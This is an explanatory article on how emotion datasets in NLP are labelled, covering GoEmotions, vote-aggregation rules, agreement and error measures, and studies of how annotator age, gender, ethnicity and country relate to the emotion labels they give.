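# Who labels the emotions? Annotator demographics, majority voting and fairness in emotion datasets

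## How does a text get an emotion label?

Emotion detection is a task in natural language processing (NLP), the computer analysis of human language. A program takes a text, such as a product review or social media post, and outputs one or more emotions, such as anger or joy. Companies use these programs to sort customer feedback and moderate online discussions, and researchers use them to study public mood and look for signs of distress.

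Most of the programs are classifiers, which developers train on thousands of texts that people have already labeled. These people, called annotators or raters, read each text and record which emotions it expresses or evokes. Annotators often disagree, so researchers usually ask several of them about each text and merge their answers into one, a step known as aggregation. The classifier learns to reproduce the merged answer, so which texts it labels as anger depends on who the annotators were, what the researchers asked them, and how the researchers merged the answers.

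### The list of emotions

Before annotators read a text, researchers choose the list of emotions they can pick from. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 154 papers and found that two lists from psychology dominate. The more common is Paul Ekman's, which has six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik's list adds anticipation and trust to the same six. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), a research competition covering more than 30 languages, still used a short list of six emotion classes.

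Six categories are quick to apply, but they are coarse. Guilt and loneliness both end up under sadness, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues point out, and joy covers everything pleasant. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of Reddit comments with a finer set of 27 emotions, including admiration, gratitude, relief, annoyance, remorse and embarrassment, plus a neutral category. Demszky and colleagues arrived at this list through two pilot rounds, on about 3,000 and 2,000 comments. They dropped boredom, doubt, indifference, calmness and "heartbroken", which annotators seldom chose or could not agree on, and added emotions that annotators had suggested, such as pride and disappointment. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains the agreement they later measured.

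Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that a longer list of labels lets annotators describe emotions more exactly but lowers their agreement and may tire them. The choice of list also changes what a label means. A comment full of regret is labeled "remorse" in GoEmotions, but when Demszky and colleagues collapse their categories into Ekman's six, the same comment counts as sadness.

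### Whose emotion is it?

Researchers can ask an annotator what the writer felt, what the text expresses, or what the annotator feels on reading it. The answers can easily differ. *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of the field (Mohammad, 2020), gives the example of a speaker who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is grim, but the speaker may be a newsreader who shows no feeling. Listeners can also differ from one another, as when supporters of rival teams react in opposite ways to the same sentence. Mohammad also considers the emotions of people mentioned in the text. If Drew writes that Jamie cannot stop gushing about a television episode, the delight is Jamie's.

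An emotion label can come from the text's author, who reports what they felt (a first-party label), or from a reader, who judges what the author felt (a third-party label). The dataset enISEAR lets researchers check readers' judgements against authors' reports. It holds 1,001 short descriptions of events, each tied to a known emotion, with the emotion word removed. Five annotators per text tried to pick the missing emotion from a list of seven. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports that they chose the wrong emotion in 27.8% of cases when the author was a man and 23.6% when the author was a woman.

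There is no such check for the reader's own feelings. Two people can report different feelings about the same text and both be right.

Questions about what a text expresses fall somewhere in between. Mohammad observes that most research aims to identify the feelings of the speaker or writer but often analyses only the words. The GoEmotions instructions blur this distinction. Annotators had to identify the emotions "expressed by the writer of the text", but they had only the comment to go on, and nobody asked the writers.

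### From Reddit comment to training label

GoEmotions is a useful example because it is widely used and carefully documented. Its creators started with a public archive of Reddit comments from 2005 to January 2019 and kept forums with at least 10,000 comments. They removed much of the offensive material, kept comments of 3 to 30 words or punctuation marks, and limited how many could come from any one forum. They also trained a rough classifier on 2,200 labelled comments and used its predictions to remove some of the comments expressing the most common emotions. This left about 315,000 comments from 482 forums, from which they randomly sampled the final 58,009.

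The researchers partly determined the mix of emotions in the dataset, so it does not show how often Reddit users are angry or grateful.

Eighty-two annotators, all native English speakers from India, labelled the comments. Three of them read each comment. They saw only the text, without the author's name or the forum. They could choose several emotions, but only ones they were reasonably confident about, and they chose "neutral" if they were not certain of any. When no two of the three shared an emotion label, two more annotators read the comment.

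To prepare the training data, Demszky and colleagues deleted every label that only one annotator had chosen, and then every comment left without a label. This removed about 3,700 of the 58,009 comments and left 54,263. Three or more annotators agreed on a label for only 17,763 of the remaining comments. In the other 36,500, the label with the most support had exactly two votes. The public release also includes each annotator's answers for all 58,009 comments, which makes GoEmotions a disaggregated dataset. Many later studies of disagreement depend on releases of this kind.

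The design can show how much readers with the same country and native language differ among themselves, but not whether readers elsewhere would have answered differently, because no second group labelled the same comments. If most annotators mark a dry American joke as disapproval, they may have missed an idiom, or the joke may be ambiguous to anyone, and the data cannot show which. The paper gives the annotators' country and language but not their age or gender, so comparisons within the pool are limited too.

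Demszky and colleagues cite earlier work in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotion largely along the same dimensions, but that work studied tone of voice, not written text. Two groups can also share a set of emotion categories and still assign the same comment to different ones. Demszky and colleagues name the all-Indian pool as a possible source of bias and leave cross-cultural checks to future research.

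Hiding the author and the forum keeps annotators from guessing based on a username, but it also removes context that would settle some cases. Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026), in *Less Is More?*, tested whether telling annotators about the author's demographics reduces disagreement over ambiguous texts, and concluded that it is not a straightforward remedy.

### Five annotators, four different labels

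In an invented example of the merging step, five annotators read the comment "My brother finally called. Three weeks late, but he called."

| Annotator | Emotions chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | annoyance |
| 2 | joy |
| 3 | relief |
| 4 | annoyance, sadness |
| 5 | disappointment |

An emotion's vote share is the number of annotators who chose it divided by the number who answered. Annoyance has a share of 2/5, or 0.4, and the other four emotions have 0.2 each. Four common rules turn these shares into training data.

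| Rule | What it keeps | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | emotions chosen by more than half | none |
| Plurality vote | the emotion with the most votes | annoyance |
| Union | every emotion that anyone chose | annoyance, joy, relief, sadness, disappointment |
| Soft labels | the vote shares themselves | annoyance 0.4; joy, relief, sadness and disappointment 0.2 each |

The first three rules produce hard labels, which mark each emotion as either present or absent. Under majority vote, the comment gets no emotion label, although all five annotators saw an emotion in it. A developer may then discard the comment or, worse, store it as an example of text without emotion. Plurality vote gives it the same label as a comment that all five annotators read as annoyed. The union keeps the joy and the relief, but treats one person's reading the same as a reading that everybody shares.

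Soft labels keep the share of annotators who chose each emotion. The shares add up to 1.2 here, not 1, because annotator 4 chose two emotions and each emotion is a separate yes-or-no question. Developers can train a classifier to match these shares. But soft labels do not record that annoyance and sadness came from the same person, or who that person was.

"Majority vote" also has more than one definition. Some researchers keep a label that gets at least half of the votes, while others require more than half. The two rules give the same result with five annotators but can differ with four. GoEmotions requires two votes whatever the size of the panel, which is 67% of a panel of three but only 40% of a panel of five. Comments went to five annotators because the first three had not agreed on any label, so the threshold is lowest for the most disputed texts. Under this rule, the comment about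 the brother is labeled "annoyance" because two of its five annotators chose that label.

The number of annotators the votes are divided by matters as much as the threshold. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three annotators label 1,677 sentences or similar segments of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with Plutchik's eight emotions. One of the three marked an emotion in only 184 segments. Where she left a blank, an emotion that both of the others marked gets a vote share of 0.67 if the blank counts as "no" and 1 if it counts as missing. The researchers treated her blanks as missing, after finding that her labels matched the others' far better on the segments she had marked. They used the vote share for soft labels and the union for hard ones, so a hard label needed only one annotator's vote, not a majority.

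### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa. For example, Asha and Ben might each read the same 100 comments and decide which ones express annoyance.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Asha: no | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 comments, which looks impressive. But both say "no" most of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree often as well. Asha says "yes" to 20% of comments and Ben to 15%, so by chance they would both say "yes" to 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% and both say "no" to 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. Chance agreement is 71%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

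kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Ordinary kappa assumes that an annotator picks one category per text. When annotators may pick several, researchers have to treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, as Ohman and Koufakou explain.

In GoEmotions, agreement values range from 0.75 for gratitude to 0.10 for grief, with joy at 0.30 and annoyance at 0.19. Demszky and colleagues calculated them from two randomly drawn answers per comment, so the values describe agreement across the pool of annotators, not between any particular pair. Agreement on gratitude is high because writers express it explicitly, with "thanks" and "thank you". Few such words signal grief or nervousness.

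Low kappa can come from careless work, an unclear question, or a text that people read in different ways, and one cannot tell which from kappa alone. High kappa also needs careful interpretation. Niu and colleagues warn that agreement can rise simply because the annotators are less diverse. If a project recruits people of similar age and background, its kappa may go up while its labels represent fewer readers.

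### Measuring a classifier's mistakes

Once the labels are fixed, researchers hold some texts back from training and compare the classifier's output for those texts with their labels. Here is an invented result for annoyance on 200 comments.

| | Classifier: annoyance | Classifier: no annoyance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: annoyance | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Label: no annoyance | 20 | 140 | 160 |

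Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that match the label, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of labelled cases that the classifier finds, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 score by reporting annoyance for every text.

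The false positive rate is the share of texts without the emotion that the classifier labels as having it. Here it is 20 of 160, or 12.5%. Because texts without annoyance far outnumber those with it, even a 12.5% rate means that two in five of the classifier's positive labels are wrong.

Researchers often summarize performance across emotions with macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. Demszky and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 0.46 on their 28 categories with BERT, a standard language model of the time, with F1 scores of 0.86 for gratitude and 0 for grief. The same kind of model reached a macro-F1 of 0.64 when they merged the categories into Ekman's six emotions plus neutral. Part of the gain comes from no longer separating grief from sadness.

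All of these measures treat the merged label as the truth. For annoyance, the GoEmotions classifier had a precision of 0.24, so about three in four of its positive answers were wrong according to the labels. But the researchers had already deleted every label that only one annotator had chosen. If one of three annotators marked a comment as annoyed and the classifier did too, the classifier's answer counted as a false positive. We don't know how many false positives arose this way, but there could have been many, because agreement between annotators was low (a kappa of 0.19).

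Annotators' labels can also be checked against the writer's own. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who labelled their own posts using the GoEmotions list. Other people then labelled the same posts. These annotators' macro-F1 against the writers' labels was 0.32 when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 when they differed on at least two of these. Five large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.40. Human recall was below 0.3 in both groups, so the annotators missed most of the emotions the writers had marked.

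The writers in this study reported what they believed their posts expressed, so a difference between what they felt and what they expressed can't easily explain the gap. Part of it must come from the long list of emotions, on which neighbouring ones are easy to confuse. Still, a classifier that matches third-party labels perfectly would have learned what readers see in a text, and these results give little reason to assume that writers would see the same emotion.

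### Who were the annotators?

Few papers describe the people who label their data, even though the labels may depend on them. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues reviewed 154 papers published between 2014 and 2022, more than 50 of which introduced a new dataset. Only a handful mentioned collecting demographic information about annotators, and most of those did not use it in their methods. The review gives no exact percentage.

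A newer and much larger count, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from NLP as a whole.

| Reported for the annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |

The researchers used a language model to extract these details and checked its output against hand-coded papers. It matched the agreed human coding in about 80% of cases, roughly as often as two human coders matched each other. They selected papers by searching for words such as "annotator" in titles and abstracts, and they caution that this may make reporting look better than it is. They counted emotion together with hate speech, humour and other subjective topics, where authors report demographics somewhat more often than elsewhere.

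Some recent emotion datasets describe their annotators in more detail. *CAREBench* (2026), which has separate first-person and third-person annotators, reports age, country of residence and personality scores for both groups. It limited recruitment to the United Kingdom and the United States to keep the level of English comparable. Readers can therefore tell whose judgements the labels contain. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found 1,901 tasks in papers from 2022 to 2025, and only 56 of them reported the annotators' country of origin, the detail that a study of culture would need first.

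## Do age, gender, ethnicity and culture change the emotions people see in a text?

Researchers can answer this question only if people from different groups label the same texts, with enough people in each group that one unusual annotator does not decide the result. Few emotion datasets meet both conditions, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks. In sentiment analysis, annotators rate a text or a speaker from negative to positive, and in other studies they rate how polite or offensive a message is. These results apply only partly to emotion, since two people can agree that a comment is negative while one reads anger in it and the other sadness.

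### Age

"Age bias" can mean that older and younger annotators label texts differently, or that programs treat texts about old age differently from texts about youth. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested for the second kind in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. They took 121 sentences containing "old", such as "Old age is worth waiting for", from a community of older bloggers, made a copy of each with "young" instead, and ran both versions through 15 popular sentiment tools. Across all the tools, the "young" version was 66% more likely to get a positive score instead of a neutral one. When they tested each tool alone, only 4 of the 15 showed a statistically significant increase.

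To find the source of this bias, Díaz and colleagues trained their own classifiers on more than a million tweets, labelled automatically as positive or negative from their emoticons. On average, the resulting classifier gave "young" sentences a probability of being positive that was 0.067 higher than that of their "old" counterparts. After the researchers removed the 13,781 tweets that mentioned "old" or "young", the difference fell to 0.006. No annotator had read the tweets, so the bias must have come from how people on Twitter write about age, and recruiting older annotators would not have fixed it.

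Ding, You and colleagues (2022) compared annotators in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*. They recruited 1,034 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and kept the 886 who completed the task properly. They used 500 short YouTube clips of people talking, from an existing dataset called MOSEI, and presented each one as a transcript, as sound, as silent video and as the complete clip, which made 2,000 items. Each annotator rated 30 items from −3 (highly negative) to 3 (highly positive), and each item received about 15 ratings. The researchers told annotators to judge the speaker's attitude, not to give their own opinion.

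Ratings rose by 0.0045 points with each year of the annotator's age. This effect is clearly significant but small, since a difference of 40 years amounts to 0.18 points on a scale six points long. The average age in the pool was 29.5, and only 17% of the ratings came from people over 40, so the data provide little evidence about annotators aged 65. The effect of age on ratings of transcripts did not differ significantly from its effect on ratings of the other versions of the clips. This suggests that the result also holds for text, although a test like this can miss small differences.

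Ding and colleagues chose sentiment because annotators agree on it more easily than on emotions. They expected demographic differences to be smallest for sentiment. If that is right, age would matter more for emotion labels than for sentiment labels, but their sentiment ratings cannot show whether it does.

### Gender

In the same ratings, gender made a difference of 0.066 points, with a p-value of 0.037, just under the 0.05 threshold below which researchers usually call a result significant. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if gender had no effect.

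Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, looked for gender differences in four existing datasets. Only one, a set of 1,000 news headlines, concerned emotion. Six annotators had scored the headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and on a scale from negative to positive. The other datasets covered sentiment, the similarity of word pairs, and how certain a writer is that a statement is true.

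In the headline data, the men gave scores near zero more often than the women, as if they saw less emotion. To test whether this could be chance, Biester and colleagues repeatedly split the six annotators into two random groups and counted how often the groups differed more than the men and women had. They found no significant difference for any emotion, with p-values between 0.28 and 0.61 after correction for multiple tests. One or two annotators with extreme scoring habits could have produced the whole pattern.

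But the headline data could hardly have shown a gender difference even if there was one. Six people can form two groups of three in only ten ways. If gender made no difference, there would still be a one in ten chance that the split into men and women showed the largest difference. So even the strongest possible result would have been weak evidence, and it's a mistake to cite this study as showing that men and women label emotions alike.

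The sentiment dataset was far larger, with 1,480 annotators and 14,071 texts, many of them about ageing. Díaz and colleagues had also recorded the annotators' age, gender and race. In this dataset, the difference between men and women was significant (p = 0.02). Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose "neutral" or one of the two extremes. This is a difference in how they used the scale, and it doesn't mean that one gender sees texts as more positive. The difference in the word-pair ratings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

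Biester and colleagues also tested whether annotators agree more with others of their own gender, and found no significant difference in any of the four datasets. Except in the headlines dataset, annotators of both genders tended to agree best with the combined answer of the whole pool. The number of annotators apparently mattered more than their gender, probably because an average over more people is steadier.

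### Politeness and offensiveness

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, compared several attributes at once. Their dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. None of its four tasks was about emotion, but two involved subjective ratings from 1 to 5. In one, 506 people rated how polite emails were, and in the other, 262 rated how offensive Reddit comments were. The table gives the average difference in points between each group's ratings and its comparison group's ratings of the same messages, with the other attributes held constant.

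| Annotators | Compared with | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | men | −0.042 | −0.022 (not significant) |
| Black | Asian | +0.192 | +0.184 |
| White | Asian | +0.060 | −0.104 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | +0.057 (not significant) | −0.405 |
| Aged 50–54 | aged 18–25 | +0.305 | −0.141 |
| Aged 60–64 | aged 18–25 | +0.249 | +0.309 |
| College degree | high school | −0.145 | −0.015 (not significant) |

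For politeness, the difference between people in their early fifties and the youngest group is about seven times the difference between women and men. The difference for a college degree is more than three times the gender difference. A study that recorded only gender would have missed both of these larger differences. Still, 0.3 points is a small difference on a five-point scale.

Some of the differences are probably less certain than they look. The statistical model accounts for some emails being more polite than others, but not for some annotators being more generous than others. Each person rated 50 messages, and these ratings are counted as independent evidence about the person's group, so a few generous raters can look like an effect of age. The politeness results vary in a way that suggests this. Compared with the youngest group, the difference is 0.291 for people aged 25 to 29, only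 0.078 for those aged 30 to 34, and 0.296 for those aged 45 to 49. There is no obvious reason for people in their early thirties to be so different. In the offensiveness results, the large figure for Hispanic annotators also has the largest standard error, which suggests that it is based on few people.

Black annotators rated the same emails as more polite and the same comments as more offensive. Pei and Jurgens point to known cultural differences in politeness, and they warn that classifiers trained on White annotators' labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black readers. But Black annotators gave higher numbers in both tasks, by almost the same amount. A general habit of choosing higher numbers would produce the same result, although different people did the two tasks. Emotion labelling has a similar problem, since some people tick more emotions than others whatever they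 read.

### What different annotators do to a classifier's score

Even small differences between annotators can change how good a classifier looks. Ding and colleagues took three sentiment classifiers trained on the original MOSEI labels and, without retraining them, compared their output with the new ratings, which they treated as the correct answers.

To find the largest possible effect, the researchers divided the annotators into 16 groups by age and gender, then used a program to find the mixes of groups whose ratings were closest to and furthest from the original labels. One classifier, MulT, correctly told positive from negative in 77.8% of cases when judged against the closest mix and 72.9% against the furthest. The difference is 4.9 percentage points, or roughly 25 clips in 500. The other two classifiers differed by 4.1 and 3.7 points. The paper's headline figure of "more than 4.5%"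 therefore applies to only one of the three classifiers, with annotator mixes chosen to maximise the difference. With a mix that matched the US population by age and gender, accuracy was at most 1.2 points below the most favourable result.

Simple comparisons between groups give a better idea of what a developer might meet in practice.

| Whose ratings count as correct | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet |
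|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 75.6% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| 30 and over | 77.2% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Women | 76.8% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| All other genders | 73.2% | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| White | 76.6% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Not white | 76.2% | 75.6% | 74.8% |

Age and ethnicity make little difference to the classifiers' scores here, which are slightly higher against the older annotators' ratings. Only gender makes a difference of more than two points, and only for two of the classifiers.

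Ding and colleagues conclude that such systems work well for people who are young, white and female and less well for others. They base this partly on another measure, the correlation between a classifier's scores and each group's average rating, which is lower for every minority group in the pool. But the minority groups also supplied fewer ratings. Women gave 73% of all ratings, so a typical clip had about eleven from women and four from everybody else. An average of four ratings is noisier than an average of eleven, so any classifier will match it less well. A fair comparison would use the same number of people from each group.

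### Ethnicity

Ding and colleagues list ethnicity among the factors that affected ratings, but acknowledge among the study's limits that they found no significant effect of ethnicity alone, only a combined effect of ethnicity and gender (p = 0.026). They suggest this may be because they recruited within a single country.

A more international study using emotion labels did find a difference, but it used film clips instead of text. In *ARBEE*, Luo, Ye and colleagues (2018) wanted to train programs to recognize emotion from body movement. They had 5,650 people from more than 100 countries label the characters in short clips with any of 26 emotions. The annotators also rated each character from 1 to 10 on valence (how positive the emotion is), arousal (how energetic) and dominance (how much in control the person seems). They could also see faces and hear the dialogue.

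For quality control, the researchers collected more than 300 sets of labels for each of nine clips, enough to compare groups of annotators. They tested each of the 26 emotions in each clip, 234 tests in all. In 17 tests, the labels depended on the annotators' ethnicity at p < 0.001, a level that fewer than one of the 234 tests would be expected to reach by chance. They found no comparable dependence on age or gender. For the three numerical ratings, ethnicity mattered in 13 of 27 tests, while age and gender together mattered in fewer than 8 of 54.

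The clearest difference was in valence. Asian annotators rated the character in one clip 5.56 on average, compared with 4.41 for White and 4.12 for African American annotators. They also gave higher average valence ratings than both groups across the control clips. Luo and colleagues suggest that Asians tend to interpret other people's emotions more positively.

That explanation does not separate ethnicity from country. About 1,200 annotators described themselves as Asian, and 1,119 annotators lived in India, so "Asian" in this study may mostly mean "living in India". The difference could come from culture, the language of the films, or how people in India use a ten-point scale, and it tells us little about Asian Americans. The recruitment may also have hidden some variation. Only people with an above-average score on an empathy questionnaire could take part, a rule the researchers introduced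 partly to exclude annotators whose answers were unlike everyone else's.

For the emotion categories, 217 of the 234 tests showed no dependence on ethnicity at that strict level. People of different ethnicities mostly chose similar labels for these clips, even where they disagreed about how positive the emotion was.

### The same text in different countries

Very few studies have asked people in several countries to label emotions in the same texts. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers wrote 400 short questions about everyday situations, such as how you would feel if you did not tip a waiter, or if someone wore black to a wedding. They translated the questions from English into Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Spanish, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five people answered each question in each of six countries: the United States,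 Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India. They chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. The researchers kept each country's majority answer, and added two more annotators when no answer had a majority.

The majority answers from Germany and India matched on only 29% of the questions. The pairs that agreed most often, Ethiopia with the Emirates and Germany with the Emirates, matched on 55%. Not tipping the waiter made most annotators feel guilty in the United States, Mexico, Ethiopia and India, but the majority answer in Germany and the Emirates was neutral.

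These differences are much larger than any in the American studies. But Belay and colleagues deliberately looked for situations that people in different cultures would feel differently about, so agreement would probably be higher for ordinary product reviews or social media posts. They also asked annotators how they themselves would feel. An Indian and a German reader may well feel differently about an unpaid tip and still agree on what an embarrassed customer's post expresses.

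Some of the disagreement would appear even without cultural differences. Two panels of five people from the same country would not always reach the same majority answer, and without comparing such panels it is hard to know how much of the 45% to 71% disagreement is due to nationality. Annotators may also differ in how readily they choose "neutral". That answer was common in both Germany and the Emirates, which helps to explain why those two countries agree so often. The German majority even chose it for the question about being accepted as a medical student, for which every other country chose joy. This may reflect how the German annotators approached the task more than it reflects German culture.

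In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, the frequency of labels also varies by language. Its Japanese texts carry the label "embarrassment" 326 times, compared with an average of about 207 across languages. The researchers attribute such differences to cultural norms, but the totals don't show whether a Japanese reader and a Swahili reader would disagree about a particular sentence.

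A better design would keep the language the same and change only the country. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) did this for hate speech. In that study, 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same English posts, with five labels per post from each country. A similar study of emotion could show whether the Indian annotators of GoEmotions read American Reddit comments differently from American readers.

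### Do people read their own group better?

So far the comparisons have been between groups of readers. But the writer also belongs to a group, and readers who share the writer's background might understand the writer better. Psychologists call this an in-group advantage. The standard reference is a 2002 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier experiments) by Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady, *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition*. This research mostly uses faces and voices, and the advantage may not extend to written text, which has no facial expression or tone of voice.

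Li and colleagues, who build on that work, tested it with social media posts that the writers had labelled themselves. Without such labels, researchers can show only that two groups of readers disagree, not which group is closer to what the writer meant. The writers were Black, White or Asian women and men from three age groups between 18 and 59. Each supplied 5 to 15 posts from the past year. Of the posts, 44% contained only text, and the rest also had images.

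Six annotators then labelled screenshots of each post. Three were in-group annotators, who matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and three were out-group annotators, who differed on at least two of these. The in-group annotators had a slightly higher macro-F1, 0.32 against 0.28.

When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, in-group annotators averaged 0.30 and the others 0.28 (p = 0.023). In-group annotators also found slightly more of the emotions that the writers had marked (recall of 0.39 against 0.35), but their precision was not significantly better.

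When the researchers merged each group's answers by majority vote and scored each post separately, the in-group's advantage looked much larger. The median F1 score was 0.29 for in-group annotators and 0.00 for out-group annotators, which means that for at least half of the posts, the out-group's merged labels had nothing in common with the writer's. The averages are a better guide to the size of the advantage, because medians can exaggerate it here. Most posts have only a few labels, so a single post scores either zero or well above zero. If one group scores zero on slightly more than half of the posts and the other on slightly less than half, their medians will be far apart although the groups hardly differ.

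Matching annotators to writers on three traits at once raised the F1 score by 0.02 to 0.04. The advantage seems real, but a company that matched its annotators this way would still get labels far from the writers' own.

The low scores matter more than the difference between them. If readers mainly failed because they came from a different background, the in-group annotators should have done well, and they did not. Part of the difficulty was in the posts themselves. Annotators did well when the writer used a word such as "happy" or "thank you", but badly when the emotion was not in the words. For example, one writer posted "Introducing Toki! :) He's a ringneck dove" and marked love, excitement and optimism. Many of the badly matched posts came from Reddit discussions, where the annotators couldn't see the comments the writer was answering. Some writers also marked their posts as neutral although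 the wording was clearly emotional. Li and colleagues suspect that some of the writers' labels were careless, but kept them because nobody else can verify what a writer felt.

Missing information cannot be the whole explanation, because the language models in the study saw the same screenshots and scored higher. The models marked more emotions than the in-group annotators and were right just as often. Both had a precision of 0.38, but the models' recall was 0.50, against 0.29 for the annotators. The human annotators could have found more of the writers' emotions in the posts. Perhaps they missed some because people who have 28 categories to consider and earn two dollars for the task stop after the most obvious emotion. In-group annotators did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity.

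The researchers also gave the models the writer's age, gender and race. The change in F1 scores was statistically significant (p = 0.0095), but the median stayed at 0.4, so the practical benefit was minimal. Knowing or sharing the writer's demographic group helped both people and models only a little.

Li and colleagues had too few posts from each subgroup to tell whether age, gender or race explained the advantage, or whether it was larger for some writers, such as those who post in African American English. All their participants lived in the United States, so the study does not show how well annotators read writers in other countries. People who share an age group and gender can still read very differently. The three annotators who labelled Hemingway for Ohman and Koufakou were all women in their mid-twenties, though with different cultural and educational backgrounds, and one marked emotions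 in far fewer passages than the other two.

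## How much of the disagreement do demographics explain?

Several of the group differences found so far are statistically significant, but they are differences between averages. A study with thousands of ratings can detect such a difference even when the groups overlap almost completely. In that case, an annotator's age or gender does little to predict how that person will label the next text.

### A small effect in numbers

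In an invented study, annotators rate the anger in a set of texts from 1 to 7. Half of them are under 30 and half are over 50. A simple model treats every rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + text + group + individual + residual

The text effect is how much angrier or calmer than average a text seems to everybody. The group effect is a shift in ratings shared by all annotators in one age group. The individual effect is how far one person's ratings usually lie above or below those of their age group. The residual is everything else, including lapses of attention and a person's particular reaction to one text.

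Suppose older annotators rate texts 0.2 points above the overall average and younger ones 0.2 below, a difference of 0.4. The table adds plausible sizes for the other parts of the variation in ratings. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of the parts add up if the parts are unrelated.

| Part of the rating | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
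| Text | 0.98 | 0.96 | 48% |
| Group | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Individual | 0.60 | 0.36 | 18% |
| Residual | 0.80 | 0.64 | 32% |

If 100 people from each group rate the same 50 texts, chance will typically shift the measured difference by about 0.09 points. The true difference is more than four times as large, so the study will almost certainly find a significant effect of age.

When an older and a younger annotator read the same text, the older one gives the higher rating in only about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% if age made no difference. Knowing an annotator's age group also barely improves predictions of that person's ratings. Predictions based only on the text are typically off by 1.02 points. Adding the annotator's age group reduces this error to 1.00, while adding the annotator's own habits, learned from many earlier ratings, reduces it to 0.80.

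Age explains 2% of the total variance in the ratings, but almost half of that total comes from some texts being angrier than others rather than from disagreement between annotators. The variance among ratings of the same text is 1.04, of which age explains 0.04, or about 4%.

### Variance explained in real datasets

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted a similar model to ten datasets of subjective judgements. They predicted each rating from what the dataset recorded about the annotator, with a separate baseline for each text. They report that this information explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance, although the figure for one of the ten datasets is 0.5%.

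The right-hand column below shows the annotators' share of the variance that remains after removing differences between texts, as in the 4% above.

| Judgement | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 4% |
| Sentiment | 3.6% | 5% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 11% |
| Social acceptability of actions | 9.7% | 15% |
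| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6% | 14% |

None of the ten datasets contains emotion labels. The closest task is sentiment, where annotators' characteristics explain about a twentieth of the disagreement. Those characteristics include some attitudes as well as demographics. The toxicity figure also includes attitudes and habits such as media use.

The irony data recorded only basic demographics, but its annotators lived in five countries, which may be why the share is higher than for the American politeness and sentiment data. An international pool does not guarantee a large effect, though, as the shares were only 0.5% and 1.7% in two datasets from volunteers in 87 countries. Hu and Collier's method can detect strong effects where they exist, since it explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, using demographics, attitudes and behaviour.

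Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found a similar figure for sexism. Six people had labelled each tweet, and the annotators came from 45 countries. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variance, far less than the content of the tweet did.

Individual differences can be much larger. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. Differences in how high the annotators rated overall accounted for 29.1% of the variance, and differences in how they rated particular items accounted for another 22.9%. Three people are too few to show how much annotators vary in general.

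### Knowing the group or knowing the person

Inferring how one person behaves from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. In the invented study, it would be a mistake to assume that a particular annotator over 50 sees more anger than a particular annotator under 30, because the younger annotator sees more in 39% of such pairs.

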